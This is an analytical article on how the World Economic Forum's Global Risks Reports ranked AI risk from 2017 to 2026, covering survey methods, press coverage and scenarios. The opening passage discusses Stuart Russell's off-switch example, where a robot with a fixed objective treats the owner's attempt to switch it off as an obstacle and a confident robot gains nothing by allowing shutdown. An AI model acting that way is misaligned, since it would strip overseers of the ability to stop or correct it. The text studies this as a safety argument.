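The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone. If the owner reaches for it, the robot learns that the plan was bad, and its own objective then requires it to stop. A robot with a fixed objective learns nothing from the owner's action and treats it only as an obstacle.

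The example also shows where the idea could fail. If the robot were certain that its plan was good, it would gain nothing by waiting, so the protection weakens as the robot becomes more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified. The protection also depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner stopped every bad plan but also half of the good ones by mistake, waiting would be worth only 4 points, no more than blocking the switch.

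Russell acknowledged that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and that they differ from one another, which makes it hard to infer their values from their behaviour. He added that inferring them this way might not be entirely desirable. A machine watching a smoker could conclude that the smoker wants lung disease. When people want different things, someone also has to decide whose wishes count. Russell claimed only that his approach offered "a glimmer of hope" for an engineering discipline of provably beneficial systems.

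He expected that companies would soon have an incentive to work on this, because customers would not buy an assistant that books a US$20,000 hotel suite or a robot that cooks the cat for dinner. This is plausible for mistakes that a customer notices at once. Companies probably have less incentive to fix a system that pleases its owner while harming someone else, or one whose faults appear only after it has become powerful.

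### Jobs and existential threats in the press

Journalists wrote mostly about jobs. Computer Weekly's *Davos* focused on the risk that AI might destroy office jobs faster than new ones appeared, and that social unrest could follow. A Reuters story in Fortune, *Davos Elites Are Increasingly Stressed About Robots Taking Your Job* (2017), reported that chief executives at the annual meeting increasingly blamed machines rather than trade for lost jobs. Silicon UK also mentioned jobs but concentrated on the need to find the right level of regulation.

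This emphasis matched the opening part of the report, where the World Economic Forum argued that technology explained industrial decline better than globalisation did. It cited research attributing 86% of the manufacturing jobs lost in the United States between 1997 and 2007 to rising productivity. City A.M. misreported this as a loss of 86% of all American manufacturing jobs. Forecasts of automation varied widely. One study put 47% of American jobs at high risk, while another, which used a different method and covered 21 countries, put the figure at 9%. Hughes was sceptical of the whole story and cited research showing that Americans' occupations had changed much more slowly since 2000 than in the nineteenth century.

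The New Economy ran an article headlined *Artificial intelligence could pose an 'existential threat'*. The phrase "existential threat" comes from a sentence in which Davies and Philbeck reported the fears of "some serious thinkers". The article also stated that the report had identified AI as one of the world's most pressing risks, but respondents had only ranked it first for harm among 12 technologies. The five most likely risks and the five with the greatest impact included weapons of mass destruction, extreme weather and data theft, but not the broad technology risk.

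Russell's proposal received less attention. The trade publication Robotics Law Journal reprinted much of the chapter as *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that February. The reprint kept Rickli's warning about weapons, without naming him, and left out Russell's box.

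## The 2018 to 2023 editions: scenarios about AI and its place in the rankings

The six editions from 2018 to 2023 discuss AI in short scenarios, in chapters on other subjects and in the survey, but none has a chapter on AI. The survey usually grouped AI with other technologies.

### Scenarios without superintelligence

The 2018 edition included brief scenarios called "Future Shocks", two of which involved AI. In one, simple programs that the World Economic Forum called "AI weeds" spread through the internet until they choke it. In the other, AI-piloted ships fish so efficiently that they empty fisheries.

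Neither scenario requires a machine as intelligent as a person, and Russell's idea of a machine that lets people switch it off would not help much with either. The weeds could have thousands of owners, or none, and each program might be harmless by itself. The fishing ships do what their owners want, so nobody who can switch them off has a reason to. Russell also expected customers to reject badly aligned products, but this fleet's customers benefit from cheap fish, at least for a while.

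*The Global Risks Report 2019* had ten more scenarios. "Emotional Disruption" was about AI that can recognise people's emotions and respond to them, which could make it easier to manipulate someone who is angry or lonely. The scenario fitted with the edition's chapter on psychological strain. "Digital Panopticon", named after a prison design in which a guard can watch every cell, was about mass surveillance.

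The technology chapter of the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020) was about digital fragmentation, in which countries adopt incompatible rules and systems. Fragmentation makes AI harder to govern, because a strict law in one country does little to stop a developer in another. Respondents that year were more worried about existing networks, and ranked data theft and cyberattacks among the ten most likely risks and the breakdown of information infrastructure sixth for impact.

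A year later, the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021) included a failure of technology governance in its list of risks. Respondents estimated when each risk would become a critical threat to the world. About 48% expected this failure of governance to become critical in three to five years, and about 50% expected the broad technology risk to do so in five to ten. Together, these answers suggest that many respondents expected governance to fail before the technologies became a critical threat.

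The World Economic Forum labelled the five-to-ten-year group "existential threats", and the broad technology risk ranked fourth in that group. The label is misleading because the group also included the collapse of an industry and a backlash against science, and because the percentages show when respondents expected a risk to become critical, not how severe they thought it would be. The Forum nevertheless wrote in its announcement, *The World Needs to Wake Up to Long-Term Risks* (2021), that these threats "dominate long-term concerns". The same respondents did not place the broad technology risk in the top ten for either likelihood or impact.

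### International efforts on AI in 2022

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2022* included a new question on how far international efforts to reduce risk had progressed in 15 areas, one of which was AI alone. For AI, 20% of respondents answered "not started", 70% "early development", 9% "established" and 1% "effective".

In Diplomatic Courier's *World Economic Forum Global Risks Report 2022*, the risk consultant Andrea Bonime-Blanc pointed out that preparedness was lowest for AI among the 15 areas. The two lowest answers made up 90% of responses for AI, 76% for the exploitation of space, and 75% for cyberattacks and misinformation. She called the results for these three areas alarming.

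These responses may be less alarming than they look. "Early development" can be a complaint or a neutral description of work on a young technology. It was roughly accurate when people answered in September and October 2021, as the European Union had proposed a law on AI that April but was years from passing it. The World Economic Forum gave autonomous weapons and bias as its two examples of what it meant by AI, and nothing in the question prompted respondents to think about value alignment.

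The answers on severity suggest that many respondents believed governments had done little about AI but also that AI was not very dangerous. Respondents chose nine of the 37 listed risks and ranked them by the damage each could do within ten years, with nine points for first place, eight for second, and so on. No technological risk reached the top ten.

This method could also obscure strong concern among a minority of respondents. Each respondent gave at most 45 points in total, so the average listed risk received about 1.2 points per person. If one respondent in ten had ranked the broad technology risk first and everyone else had left it out, it would have averaged only 0.9 points.

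The World Economic Forum thought that the absence of technological risks might be a "possible blind spot". In a fuller comment, it said that respondents might have found these risks less relevant than others or might have overlooked the potential damage of cyber-risks. The remark was mainly about computer security, so it is weak evidence that the Forum thought people were underrating AI.

The World Economic Forum added that technological risks such as digital inequality and cybersecurity failure became less prominent further into the future. The broad technology risk, by contrast, was absent from the top ten threats for both the next two years and the following three, but ranked eighth for the period five to ten years ahead.

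### The rankings from 2015 to 2023

The table gives the place of the broad technology risk in each edition.

| Edition | Name of the risk | Listed risks | Measure | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Massive and widespread misuse of technologies | 28 | Likelihood and impact | Outside both top tens |
| 2016 | Adverse consequences of technological advances | 29 | Likelihood and impact | Outside both top tens |
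| 2017–2020 | Adverse consequences of technological advances | 30 | Likelihood and impact | Outside both top tens every year |
| 2021 | Adverse outcomes of technological advances | 35 | Likelihood and impact; when it becomes critical | Outside both top tens; 4th for 5–10 years |
| 2022 | Adverse outcomes of technological advances | 37 | Severity over ten years; when it becomes critical | Outside the top ten for severity; 8th for 5–10 years |
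| 2023 | Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies | 32 | Severity over two and ten years | 32nd; 18th |

The last column is not reliable evidence of a trend. A risk outside the top ten of 30 could have ranked anywhere from 11th to 30th. The fall from fourth in 2021 to eighth in 2022 is also doubtful, because the question seems to have changed. The share of respondents who placed the risk in the five-to-ten-year period dropped from 50.2% to 14.9%, but the shares for most other risks dropped too. In 2022 the three shares for the failure of climate action add up to 105%, so respondents could evidently name the same risk for more than one period.

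Even the World Economic Forum has mixed up these measures. Its *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) lists the eighth-place ranking from 2022 in a comparison of how severe people thought the risks were, but that ranking came from the question about timing. No technological risk made the 2022 top ten for severity.

Respondents had a clearer view of what the broad technology risk might lead to. In 2016, the Wharton School had noted the risk's growing links with unemployment and social instability. In 2018, respondents paired adverse consequences of technological advances with unemployment more often than they paired any other two risks. This fits the press coverage of the 2017 edition, which was mostly about jobs. But it does not show that respondents thought either risk was severe, because someone who expects automation to cause a modest loss of jobs would choose this pair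 as readily as someone who expects mass unemployment.

The link is hard to follow after 2020 because the World Economic Forum stopped asking respondents for pairs of connected risks. In 2021 it asked them which risks would drive the ones that worried them most, and in 2022 it asked which risks the most severe ones would aggravate.

### Last place in 2023

*The Global Risks Report 2023* drew on more than 1,200 experts, who scored the severity of 32 risks over two and ten years. Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies ranked last over two years and 18th over ten. The cost-of-living crisis ranked first over two years, and the failure to mitigate climate change ranked first over ten.

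The broad technology risk also rose the most in severity between the two periods, by 35.9%, according to BRINK News' *Longer-Term Risks Dominated by Technological and Environmental Concerns*. Biodiversity loss rose second most, by 21%, while the severity of the cost-of-living crisis fell by 15.5%.

The percentage makes this rise look a little more dramatic than it was. Respondents scored risks from 1 to 7, and the same gain in points is a larger percentage increase when the starting score is low. For example, a gain of 1.2 points is an increase of about 35% from a score of 3.4, but only 22% from 5.4. Still, the risk overtook 14 others, so respondents expected it to matter much more by the early 2030s.

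The survey ran from 7 September to 5 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, eight weeks after the survey closed, and the World Economic Forum published the report on 11 January 2023. Many people had therefore just begun to use the chatbot when they read the last-place ranking, but no respondent had seen ChatGPT when answering the survey.

The World Economic Forum itself said more about AI than the scores suggest. It expected work on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology to continue quickly, often with few rules on the use of the results. It warned of more misinformation and of "unmanageably rapid churn" in manual and office jobs.

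In the chapter on the next ten years, the World Economic Forum also expected private companies to drive much of the development of military technology, including AI. It warned that swarms of cheap drones could attack bases and fuel tanks, which is close to what Rickli had feared in 2017. An arms race would slow agreement on safety rules, and the Forum wanted arms control to stop a cyberattack from escalating into an exchange with lethal autonomous weapons.

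### What a low rank can mean

The definition may partly explain this. The 2023 entry named AI together with brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geoengineering, quantum computing and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). The 2021 definition was almost the same but did not name the metaverse.

Respondents may score a bundle of technologies by roughly averaging its members, although in principle it should score at least as high as the most dangerous one, because a disaster caused by any of them would count. Suppose a respondent would give AI 6 out of 7 and each of the other five technologies 3. Scoring the bundle by its worst member gives 6, while a rough average gives 3.5, which barely reflects the concern about AI.

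Other risks in the rankings also covered some of the harm that people expected from AI. Misinformation and disinformation, new to the list in 2023, ranked 16th over two years and 11th over ten. The concentration of digital power rose from 29th over two years to 17th over ten. Employment crises fell from 19th to 23rd, so respondents did not rank unemployment high in the long run, although the link to unemployment was the one cited most often in 2018.

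The short horizon also matters. A respondent in September 2022 could have thought AI extremely dangerous and still have expected it to do little harm by late 2024. Even ten years may have seemed too short to anyone who still believed the forecast in the 2015 edition.

Respondents answered in autumn 2022, during a war in Ukraine, high inflation and an energy crisis, and these events probably influenced their scores too. The World Economic Forum gave a similar explanation for the fall of infectious diseases from sixth to 27th in the ten-year ranking in a single year, which it attributed to "pandemic fatigue" and a tendency to focus on newer and more visible crises. If people could lose interest so quickly in a danger that had killed about 6.6 million people, the biases that the 2007 edition described may well have lowered AI's score too.

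The change in survey method may account for some of the fall, since respondents picked nine risks out of 37 in the earlier survey but scored each of 32 in the later one. It is unlikely to account for all 21 places, and the longer record supports the World Economic Forum's explanation. In the January 2020 edition, infectious diseases ranked tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. A year later, after the pandemic had begun, they ranked first for impact and fourth for likelihood.

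Given this record, the survey can be criticised for following the news instead of anticipating it. The usual defence is that the survey measures perception and does not forecast, so the rise and fall of infectious diseases in the rankings shows how respondents' views changed. The World Economic Forum puts the word "perception" in the survey's name, and described the 2023 scores as the "perceived likely impact" of each risk.

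The defence is fair, but it also applies to AI. AI's last place in 2023 is evidence of what the World Economic Forum's network was worried about in one particular month, and tells us almost nothing about how dangerous AI was. The Forum also does not always treat the scores as pure opinion. When it suspected a blind spot in 2022, it must have thought that respondents had failed to see something real.

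### AI as a separate risk

In the 2024 edition, based on the first survey after ChatGPT's release, the World Economic Forum listed AI separately from other frontier technologies. AI ranked 29th over two years and sixth over ten. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranked it 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise from the two-year to the ten-year ranking of any listed risk. The remaining frontier technologies ranked 33rd and 25th. This gap suggests that the earlier combined category may have hidden some concern about AI, though respondents' views could also have changed over three years.
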